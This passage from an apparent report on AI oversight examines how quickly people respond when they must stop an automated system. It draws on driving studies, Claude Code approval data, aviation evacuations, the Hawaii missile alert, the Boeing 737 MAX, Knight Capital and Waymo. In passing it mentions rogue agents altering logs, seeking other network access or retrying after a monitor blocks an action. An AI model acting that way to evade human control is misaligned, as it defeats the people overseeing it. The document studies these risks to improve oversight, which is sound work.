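The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of having more time is the most relevant to AI oversight. Zhang and colleagues explain it by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. An engineer who opens an unclear alert doesn't know how much time is left, and may investigate at a pace that suits a minor fault while an agent is copying a database. Drivers also respond faster on a second attempt, so a team that has rehearsed a shutdown several times will probably be faster in the next rehearsal than in its first real emergency.

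*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines how widely response times vary. In a simulator at 70 miles per hour, a recorded voice asked 26 drivers at intervals to take control or hand it back. There was no emergency, and the drivers were told to wait until they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the detailed results.

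| Before the request | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 1.98 seconds | 4.57 seconds | 25.75 seconds |
| Reading a magazine | 3.18 seconds | 6.06 seconds | 20.99 seconds |

At that speed, a car travels about 140 meters in the median response time of drivers who were watching the road, and about 800 meters in the slowest. Each driver took over about a dozen times per session, so the range reflects variation within each driver as well as differences between drivers. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers should allow for the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

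An average can hide the slowest responses. Suppose an organization stops its agents in four minutes nine times out of ten, and takes 40 minutes the tenth time because nobody hears the alert. Its mean response time is 7.6 minutes. If a harm takes ten minutes to occur, the organization looks fast enough by its mean, but it responds too late one time in ten. Cutting the usual response from four minutes to two would lower the mean without preventing any of these failures. Anyone who plans around one figure, as aircraft designers do when they assume a reaction time for pilots, has to decide how many of the slowest responses that figure should cover.

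Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and report that takeover times typically have such a tail, with some drivers needing much longer than the average. Some drivers never reacted at all, and published averages leave them out because there was no time to record, much as the average for the thesis students excluded those who never finished. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their averages too short. They also found that where the average was longer, the times usually varied more (the correlation was 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also tend to make them less predictable.

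Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, which may make people look slower than they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who face no real danger have less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. A company can't apply any of these figures directly to a plan for stopping an AI agent, because a driver only has to grip the wheel and look at the road, while an engineer has to work out from a log what the agent is doing.

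### People approving what AI agents do

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. The company sees such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

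An approval rate can't show by itself whether users read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. The rate mostly reflects how often the agent asks for something objectionable. It also covers only the requests that users are shown. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

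Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it. To measure attention, a study needs to include some requests that a careful person would certainly refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught by less than one percentage point.

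Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline Mackworth found, though these testers also had growing reason to expect that the next request would be harmless. Part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of the later results.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a mistake would not harm them, and people may take more care with their own files. Even so, the 13.6% rate would have to improve a lot before human approval could count as a dependable safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

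Interruptions are another sign of whether people are watching. According to Blockchain News's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic report, new users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions and interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns. Experienced users let every action through in over 40% of sessions and interrupted in about 9% of turns. They may have stopped checking each step in advance and begun to step in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the report, describes the change as a gradual build-up of trust, some of which may be users adjusting the settings to their liking.

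These figures show that many people pay at least some attention to their agents. They don't show how many bad actions went uninterrupted, or how long an agent had been going wrong before the user stepped in. Interrupting also comes later than refusing permission, so a user who auto-approves every action may not see a problem until the command has finished.

People may not realize that they have stopped paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, users often failed to check an agent's work properly and were unaware of it. The sample is very small, but the result matters to whether organizations overestimate their oversight, because a manager who asks staff how carefully they review agents will hear only about the lapses they noticed. People can also mistake a shortcut for a careful check. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems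 in practice* sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, although tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for.

### From one watcher to an organization

Participants in nearly all these experiments knew that researchers were studying them, which probably made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not what the evaluation was about, and still missed most of the dangerous commands. Dewis and colleagues suspect that asking people about mind wandering kept them focused on the task, so the true rate of mind wandering may be higher.

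The experiments were also short and eventful. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers heard a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they were awake, seated and expecting the next one. An on-call engineer may go months without a serious alert and then get one at three in the morning. The laboratory times don't include waking up, finding a laptop and logging in, which could easily take longer than the responses the experiments measured.

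A driver can take the wheel without asking anyone, but stopping an AI agent may take several people. Each of them can be distracted or slow to believe the alert, and each delay holds up the people who act next. A second reviewer could also catch what the first one missed, though the evidence for this is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another in which it made no difference.

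## Drills and certification tests compared with real emergencies

A drill can time steps that the laboratory experiments left out, such as reaching the person on call and waiting for them to log in. An organization that has run one has better grounds for its estimate than one that has only guessed. But the organizers of a drill choose when it happens and what goes wrong, and the participants usually know that nothing is at stake. Aviation is useful for checking whether rehearsed times predict real ones, because US regulators have required timed evacuation tests since 1965 and investigators have reconstructed the timing of some real evacuations.

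### The 90-second evacuation

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds. It can run a full evacuation with volunteers or calculate the time from earlier tests. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, the limit was 120 seconds when the FAA first imposed it on airlines in 1965. The agency cut it to 90 in 1967, citing better escape slides, which affect how fast people can leave but not how long they have before a fire reaches them.

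The test is demanding in some ways. Only half the exits work, the cabin is dark apart from emergency lighting, and bags and blankets lie in the aisles. The federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, forbid rehearsals and exclude anyone who took part in such a test in the previous six months. Neither the crew nor the passengers may know in advance which exits will open.

In other ways the test is easier than a real emergency. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* points out that the volunteers know they will evacuate soon after boarding, and that some of them work for the manufacturer. The crew may come from an airline that has ordered the aircraft, and the manufacturer trains them in evacuation shortly before the test. The volunteers don't stop to take bags, because none of the bags are theirs. The society could find no test in which both exits of a pair were out of use,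 although a real fire can block both. Airbus checked the volunteers' agility before testing its A380, which was a sensible way to prevent injuries but probably excluded some of the slowest people.

In *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the evidence behind the 90-second evacuation standard. The auditors read 40 investigations of evacuations from 2008 to 2018. Only seven contained enough information to work out how long the evacuation took, and the times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. The five evacuations that followed accidents all took longer than 90 seconds.

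| Flight | People aboard | Evacuation time | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic International 405 (2015) | 101 | 1:48 | Attendants did not hear the signal to evacuate |
| American 383 (2016) | 170 | 2:11 | Attendants could not contact the cockpit; passengers took bags |
| British Airways 2276 (2015) | 170 | 2:32 | Cabin crew and pilots did not communicate |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | 155 | 3:00 | Passengers had ignored the safety briefing; some tried to take bags |
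| Delta 1086 (2015) | 132 | 5:00 | Poor coordination between cabin and cockpit; passengers took bags and used phones |

In four of the five accidents, communication between the cockpit and the cabin broke down. In two of them, people were leaving the aircraft while an engine was still running.

The FAA objected that these times have no bearing on the certification requirement, which is a benchmark under fixed conditions. It argued that what matters in a real accident is whether people can get out in the time they have. Nobody died on the American or British Airways flights, so an evacuation slower than the benchmark was fast enough. Whether people stop an AI agent soon enough likewise depends on how their response time compares with the time available.

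Repeating the same test as a benchmark shows whether one aircraft empties faster than another, and a company that times the same shutdown drill every quarter can learn whether it is improving. But it is a mistake to compare the benchmark time with the time available in a real emergency. The inspector general replied to the FAA that the 90-second test is the only standard meant to show how many passengers can safely evacuate an aircraft, so people are bound to read it as a prediction.

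Manufacturers also run the full test less often than they used to. From 2010 to 2017 they ran it twice and relied on calculations nine times. The FAA certified one model in 2018 based partly on a test from 1974. For another aircraft, the manufacturer used 12-year-old data that put the evacuation through one door under the 90-second limit, although three-year-old data would have put it over. A third manufacturer left the flight attendants' exit times out of its calculation because their final sweep of the cabin had made the evacuation longer. A shutdown time is equally weak evidence if an AI company measured it before giving its agents new tools or running ten times as many of them.

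More realistic tests are difficult because volunteers get hurt, which is why the FAA leaves out smoke. Its seat-size trials, described in *Aircraft Cabin Evacuation Standards* (2022), used only able-bodied adults under 60. Simulations avoid the danger. Particle News' *FAA-Commissioned Study Finds Retrieving Carry-Ons During Evacuations Endangers Lives* reports that University of Greenwich researchers modeled 4,000 evacuations of a 185-person jet with half its exits available. The average time was 121 seconds when nobody took a bag and 200 seconds when three-quarters of the passengers did. Congress had given the FAA until May 2025 to finish a study of how today's passengers and their luggage affect evacuations. A year after that deadline, Senator Duckworth's office (2026) complained that the study was still incomplete.

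### Japan Airlines flight 516

On January 2, 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and hit a coast guard aircraft standing on the runway. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died. The A350 stopped on the grass, on fire, and all 379 people aboard got out before the flames reached the cabin. Regulators had certified the model to evacuate up to 440 passengers within 90 seconds.

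Japan Airlines first said that everyone had escaped by 6:05 p.m., 18 minutes after landing (NHK World-Japan, 2024). Aviación al Día's *How Japan Airlines crew led 367 passengers to safety from a burning plane* (2024) noted that it was not yet clear how much of this time people had spent going down the slides. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) puts the last exit seven minutes earlier and separates the stages of the evacuation.

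| Time (p.m.) | Event | Time since the aircraft stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5:48:14 | Aircraft stops | 0:00 |
| About 5:51:30 | Crew open the two front doors | About 3:15 |
| About 5:55 | An attendant opens the rear left door | About 6:45 |
| 5:58 | The captain leaves last | About 9:45 |
| About 5:58 | Fire spreads to the cabin | About 10:00 |

More than three minutes passed before anyone could leave, over twice the 90 seconds in the standard, and getting everyone out then took another six and a half minutes. Those six and a half minutes aren't directly comparable with the test, because only three of the eight exits opened, one of them late, and the last few minutes include the captain's search for people still in the smoke.

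The captain decided to evacuate as soon as the aircraft stopped, so hesitation did not cause the initial delay. The evacuation alarm, the public address system and the intercom no longer worked, and the pilots were following a checklist to shut down the engines. Two attendants noticed that the cockpit door had come loose, went in, received the order in person and shouted it to a colleague. The crew then checked for danger outside before opening the front doors. The investigators don't say how much of the three minutes each step took.

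The decision was therefore quick, but passing it on was slow because the accident had also damaged the means of communication. AI companies can face the same problem if the staff who must stop an agent coordinate through a chat or paging system that the agent can disrupt. A drill with everyone in one room would not reveal this problem.

The order also spread unevenly through the cabin. Attendants at five exits saw fire outside and had to stay there to keep passengers from opening the doors. Some passengers, following an earlier instruction to stay low near their seats, did not realize the evacuation had begun and were still waiting when the captain found them. The attendant at the rear left door never received an order. As the smoke thickened, she checked outside for fire and leaking fuel, then opened the door herself. About 20 to 30 people left through it. Japan Airlines' rules allow attendants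 to start an evacuation if there is a fire and the captain does not immediately give a command. Without that rule, she might have spent longer trying to reach the captain.

Everyone survived partly because the fire took about ten minutes to reach the cabin. Certification required the A350's fuselage panels to resist a burner flame for only five minutes. If the fire had reached the cabin after five minutes, people would still have been aboard and the rear door would still have been shut.

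Training probably helped too. The Japan Transport Safety Board lists the crew's emergency training within the previous year among the factors that may have prevented serious injuries. Two of the attendants had been flying for only three or four months, so they had little experience to draw on. Two employees of the airline's group who were traveling as passengers had also taken an evacuation course, and they helped direct the people around them.

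The air traffic controllers had no such preparation for the warning that might have prevented the collision. Seven seconds after the coast guard aircraft crossed the line where it should have stopped, a monitoring system in the control tower displayed an alert that stayed on until after the crash, but the controller did not notice it. The tower had no rules for responding to these alerts and no training course on them. Training might not have been enough, since the alert made no sound, but a drill could have revealed that problem before anyone relied on the alert.

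A real emergency can also provide the conditions for a better test. Some of the crew on flight 516 had given up on their megaphones during the evacuation, so in 2025 the investigators measured how well people could hear a megaphone of the same type in another A350. They simulated the noise of the engine that had kept running and of the crew calming passengers, as the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025) describes.

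### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same systems.

Hawaii's false missile alert arose from a drill. MPR News' *Hawaii worker thought missile alert real* (2018) explains that the night supervisor began the drill without notice at 8:05 a.m. by calling the incoming day shift. The supervisor chose the shift change because responding properly would be hard then, according to TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds*. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise," and sent a live alert at 8:07. Other officers who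 heard the recording knew that it was an exercise. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* notes that Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators could not fully check the officer's account because the officer refused to speak to them.

The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) shows that state officials took about three minutes to find out that the missile alert was false and another 35 to correct it. By 8:10, they had confirmed with the military that there was no missile. They soon canceled the alert, which stopped it from going out again but did not notify the people who had already received it. Officials posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and sent one to phones and broadcasters at 8:45.

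Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports the FCC's finding that Hawaii's emergency management agency had held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert, far more than is normal. But the agency had no plan for correcting a false alert and did not require a second officer to confirm an alert before it went out. The drills could make staff faster at issuing a warning without making them faster at withdrawing it. Similarly, a company that practices turning off one AI agent could be slow to find and stop the other agents that the first one had started.

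The case also shows a risk of making drills more realistic. The drill came without warning, at an awkward time, and with a message that sounded real. These features help test response time, but they are dangerous when a participant can set off the real system. A surprise drill of an AI shutdown needs a way to stop a mistaken response from disabling a service customers depend on.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

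An emergency at one organization can't show whether better-prepared organizations generally do better, but the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare many countries at once. Only months earlier, the Global Health Security Index had scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both went on to have far more deaths per person than many countries with lower scores.

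Early studies found little relation between countries' scores on the index and how well they handled COVID-19. In 2020 Haider and colleagues reported that the scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected and responded to the disease, or with their death rates from it. Abbey and colleagues found that the scores did not predict how well a group of mostly wealthy countries responded.

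Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favorable result in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The early comparisons had used reported deaths, which make a country with good testing and records look worse than one that misses most of its cases. The age adjustment matters because wealthy countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous for old people.

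The reanalysis corrects a serious flaw in the earlier work, although some of its researchers had helped produce the index and had an interest in the index's success. It can't establish that preparation caused the lower mortality, since countries that score well differ from the others in many ways. The main limitation for AI oversight is that the reanalysis measured deaths, not speed. It gives some reason to think that laboratories, plans and trained staff help, but a government can't tell from a high score how many days it will take to respond.

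### Why drills make people look fast

An announced drill skips much of the response chain. Responders are awake and at their desks, and the one engineer who understands the system is available. The drill often begins with a message that an agent is doing something harmful, so nobody has to detect the problem and little diagnosis is needed. For a hypothetical company that needs 30 minutes to stop an agent, such a drill might time little more than the last five.

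Participants also know the right answer in advance. If every drill ends with a shutdown, a team that shuts the system down without reading the alert will get a fast time. Including some harmless alerts would show whether people can tell which ones require a shutdown and how long they take to decide. Stopping a test system also does no harm, so an engineer who is only fairly sure a shutdown is needed has no reason to call a manager first.

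People may take a drill less seriously than a real emergency, as drivers may in a simulator, and so respond more slowly. But the conditions that organizers control mostly shorten the measured time. To compensate, the US nuclear regulator requires extra time beyond what plant staff need in a demonstration.

The sociologist Lee Clarke gives a less innocent explanation of why organizations accept such weak evidence. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke describes "fantasy documents," plans for disasters that the planners have little experience of and little ability to control. These plans mainly serve to persuade the public, and often the organization itself, that someone has the danger under control. Planners make the claim plausible by likening the disaster to something familiar. US civil defense officials, for example, compared evacuating before a nuclear war to evacuating before a hurricane.

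An AI company makes a similar comparison if it treats a rogue agent as an ordinary software outage. Unlike an outage, a rogue agent can alter its own logs or look for another way onto the network. Clarke's theory doesn't prove that any particular plan is a fantasy, and a plan that reassures people may also work. Restricting agents' access after a slow drill is a sign that an organization is using the drill as a test, while repeating the exercise under easier conditions until the time looks good suggests that the purpose is reassurance.

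### What exercises can show about AI oversight

Studies of emergency exercises generally support running them. In a 2017 review of research on exercises in health care and public health, Skryabina and colleagues found that participants tended to report knowing their plans better and feeling more confident using them, and that exercises exposed gaps in the plans. There was much less evidence about how participants performed in later emergencies. Greater confidence is also a mixed benefit if people already overestimate their speed.

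An organization can learn more from a slow drill than from a fast one. A team that takes 40 minutes when everyone is present and the alert is clear will probably not manage ten minutes at night with an unclear alert. If a team takes four minutes in the same easy drill, the organization learns that the switch works and the staff know how to use it, but a real response could still take an hour.

Published exercises about AI tend to be discussions rather than timed shutdowns. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought government and company experts together to talk through a simulated AI security incident, and it used the lessons in a 2025 guide to sharing information about such incidents. RAND, a research organization, published the results of a 2025 exercise in which participants played senior US officials dealing with cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled.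 Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, but they can't measure response time because nobody has to find and stop a running system.

Some respondents to ISACA's survey said their organizations regularly test a shutdown process, but the published results don't include how long the tests took. To measure the full response time, organizers would have to run a harmless test agent without telling the people on call. They would time the response from the agent's first suspicious action until someone confirmed that the agent and everything it had started were no longer running. They would also have to record the drills in which nobody noticed the agent.

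## Accidents where the human response was slower than assumed

Because accidents are unplanned, investigators can learn from them how long people take to respond when the alarms are confusing and the harm is real. Occasionally they also learn how long the designers expected people to take. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX airliner assumed that pilots would react within seconds. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relied on people to step in, but their cases have produced no comparable figure for the expected response time.

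### Boeing 737 MAX: several alerts at once

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilts the stabilizer (the small horizontal wing on the tail) to bring the nose down. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which its wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down when it didn't need to.

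Boeing relied on the pilots to correct this. The company assumed that they would treat the problem as a known fault called a runaway stabilizer and respond within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. FAA guidance likewise allowed pilots one second to recognize an emergency and three to react, BNN Bloomberg reported. The FAA's flight test guide also let manufacturers assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve unusual forces on the controls.

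An international panel that reviewed the aircraft's certification for the FAA set out the reasoning in numbers, which Bellamy (2019) reports. MCAS moves the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responds in four seconds has to correct for

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which should be manageable. But in March 2016 Boeing had raised the most that one activation could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At the same rate, that takes about nine seconds, so a pilot who needed that long would face more than twice the movement in the calculation. The panel could find no studies that supported the FAA's reaction times.

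The assumed reaction also affected how much protection the rest of the design needed. Boeing expected a timely response, so it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major," two levels below "catastrophic." That rating did not require safeguards such as a second sensor. Boeing's analysis is the closest parallel to a safety argument that relies on people stopping an AI agent in time. If people take longer to respond than assumed, the hazard is worse than its rating, and the designers may have left out a safeguard because of that rating.

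Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as 2012. That November, an engineer described two pilots handling a runaway stabilizer during a steep turn in a simulator. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, while the other took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic." The engineer asked whether to raise the hazard rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough." Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated both results in six internal documents and called four seconds typical. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The program's former chief engineer told committee staff that he had learned of the slower result only while preparing for their interview.

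One of the two pilots, a professional test pilot, had already taken longer to respond than the aircraft allowed, though two pilots are too few to show how often a crew would be slow. The danger came from the slow responses, as it does when drivers take back control of a car.

The simulator tests were also easier than the real failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the test pilots felt the nose drop but did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

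Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a faulty sensor. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this with a switch on the control wheel, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but they did not fully correct the last few. All 189 people aboard died.

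A similar fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it with the switch about three seconds after the push ended, or 12 seconds after it began. After a second push, the crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer requires. But the stabilizer was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before the crash. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

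Both crews' first reactions were slower than Boeing had assumed, but both aircraft were still flying afterward. The pilots also had to work out that the pushes would continue until they cut the power. Boeing's four seconds covered only the first reaction, while the crews' survival depended on how long the full response took. Correcting one push at a time has the same weakness as a monitor that blocks one action and leaves an AI agent free to try another.

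The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Multiple alerts add to a crew's workload and make it harder to tell which procedure should come first. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers check their assumptions about pilots' reactions against every alert a failure can produce. It also asked the FAA to develop validated ways of testing those assumptions and to require cockpit systems that make the most urgent action clear.

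The NTSB did not measure how many seconds the alerts added to the crews' responses, and the delay may have had other causes. Boeing had not told most 737 MAX pilots that MCAS existed. That can't fully explain the second crash, because by then the FAA had required the flight manual to include instructions to cut the motor's power and leave it off.

Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News. A US law will require manufacturers of certain new aircraft to base assumed response times on test data, analysis or another technical method once the FAA issues related rules (govinfo). Boeing has also proposed giving crews of the 737-10, a new version of the MAX, a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings (Federal Register, 2025).

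An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems could set off separate alerts about logins, network traffic and a failing service, each with its own instructions. A company that measures its shutdown time using one clear alert repeats the mistake Boeing made in its simulator test. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), an aviation industry paper, also treats testing with representative users as a core best practice. For an AI company, that means testing whoever is on call, not just the engineers who built the shutdown tool.

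### Knight Capital: no procedure for stopping

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's software flooded the US stock market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stockbrokers, reconstructed that morning's events in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

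Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed the eighth. On that server, the setting meant to turn on the new code instead started a program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The old program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading and made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight depended on people to catch such errors. Its main risk monitor displayed trades only after they had happened and could not block new ones. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show the trading limits, so the person watching had to know them. Knight's compliance staff had nevertheless concluded that its controls satisfied a new SEC rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.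 There is no sign that Knight asked how fast people could use the controls before judging them adequate, so the case isn't an example of an estimate that turned out to be too short.

At about 8:01 a.m., well before the harm began, an internal system at Knight started emailing a group of staff about an error, which it identified by the old program's name. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC doesn't report how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary morning, so these may stand out only in hindsight.

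Knight's senior staff noticed the problem as soon as the market opened, when they saw trades piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account collected them from several sources. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the software kept trading.

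In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a software fault, but here it made the problem worse by letting incoming orders activate the old program on those servers too. A rehearsal on a copy of the system might have revealed this.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Disconnecting the software early would have interrupted customers' orders, but probably at a small fraction of that cost. The SEC doesn't say whether anyone suggested disconnecting it or felt unable to order it, so a lack of authority is only a possible explanation for the delay. The SEC did find that the firm had not decided in advance when staff should disconnect the system.

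OpenAI's rule that responders must pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes would have required Knight's staff to stop the faulty trading, but only after two-thirds of it was over. When harm builds up this fast, staff need permission to stop the system before diagnosing the problem, and practice in doing so.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to learn this. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

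### Waymo: requests that arrive together

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at the unlit signals, some of them in the middle of intersections. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait until someone answers.

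Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they worked well in smaller outages, and the company is adapting them to its current scale. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) adds that staff usually answer promptly. Neither document gives a response time or says how many requests staff could handle at once. In effect, the design assumed demand would stay near its usual level.

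The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and later move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
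| About 5:00 | Requests for help rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car blocks on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:55 | City staff call again; at about the same time, Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo saw little sign of trouble for five hours, then took almost an hour to suspend the service. The suspension did not clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked afterwards, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

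Waymo's cars handled most dark traffic signals well, making more than 7,000 successful crossings that day by the company's count. Its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., some for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. In over 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but a stalled car could still delay an ambulance behind it.

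Staffing that looks generous on average can fail when requests arrive together. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. In a hypothetical case, one operator serves 40 cars and each car needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, so the operator is busy for only 20 minutes an hour. But if all 40 cars need help at the same moment, the operator, still spending 30 seconds on each, finishes helping the last one after 20 minutes.

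Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for slow answers on its backup, an emergency hotline, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, including 53 minutes on one call. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, points out that staff may have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

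Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that the cars there ask for help less often. Neither of these main remedies depends on staff responding faster. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency without getting effective help.

AI companies can also program an agent to pause and wait for a person. This is a good default as long as waiting does no harm, but in the Waymo case the car became an obstacle while it waited. Many AI agents run on the same model, so a single flaw or misleading instruction could make thousands of them trigger a monitor at once. Staff would then face a long queue of alerts and several kinds of warning. If they had no authority to stop all the agents together, they would have to deal with them one by one.

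### Accidents that people prevented

These cases show that people are sometimes slower than a design requires, but not how often. On the flight before Lion Air's crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. After the flight software pushed the nose down several times, the captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor. He restored it, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and the crew flew on, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The NTSB described this successful response because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

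These three flights don't show how often crews can stop the fault. Investigators examined them because two of the three crews failed, and they seldom study a problem that somebody corrects before anyone is hurt. If people stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous faults, accident reports would still consist almost entirely of the failures. Slow responses that happened to do no damage also tend to be missing from the reports, so we can't use them to estimate a typical response time either.

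Response times can remain unclear even after a much-discussed incident. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that Waymo at first withheld its count of stalled cars. It later published the total, but the city still doesn't know how long each car waited or where. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. An AI company that wants to know how often its staff act in time would need to log every intervention, including those that prevented any harm.

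## Red-team tests of detection and coverage

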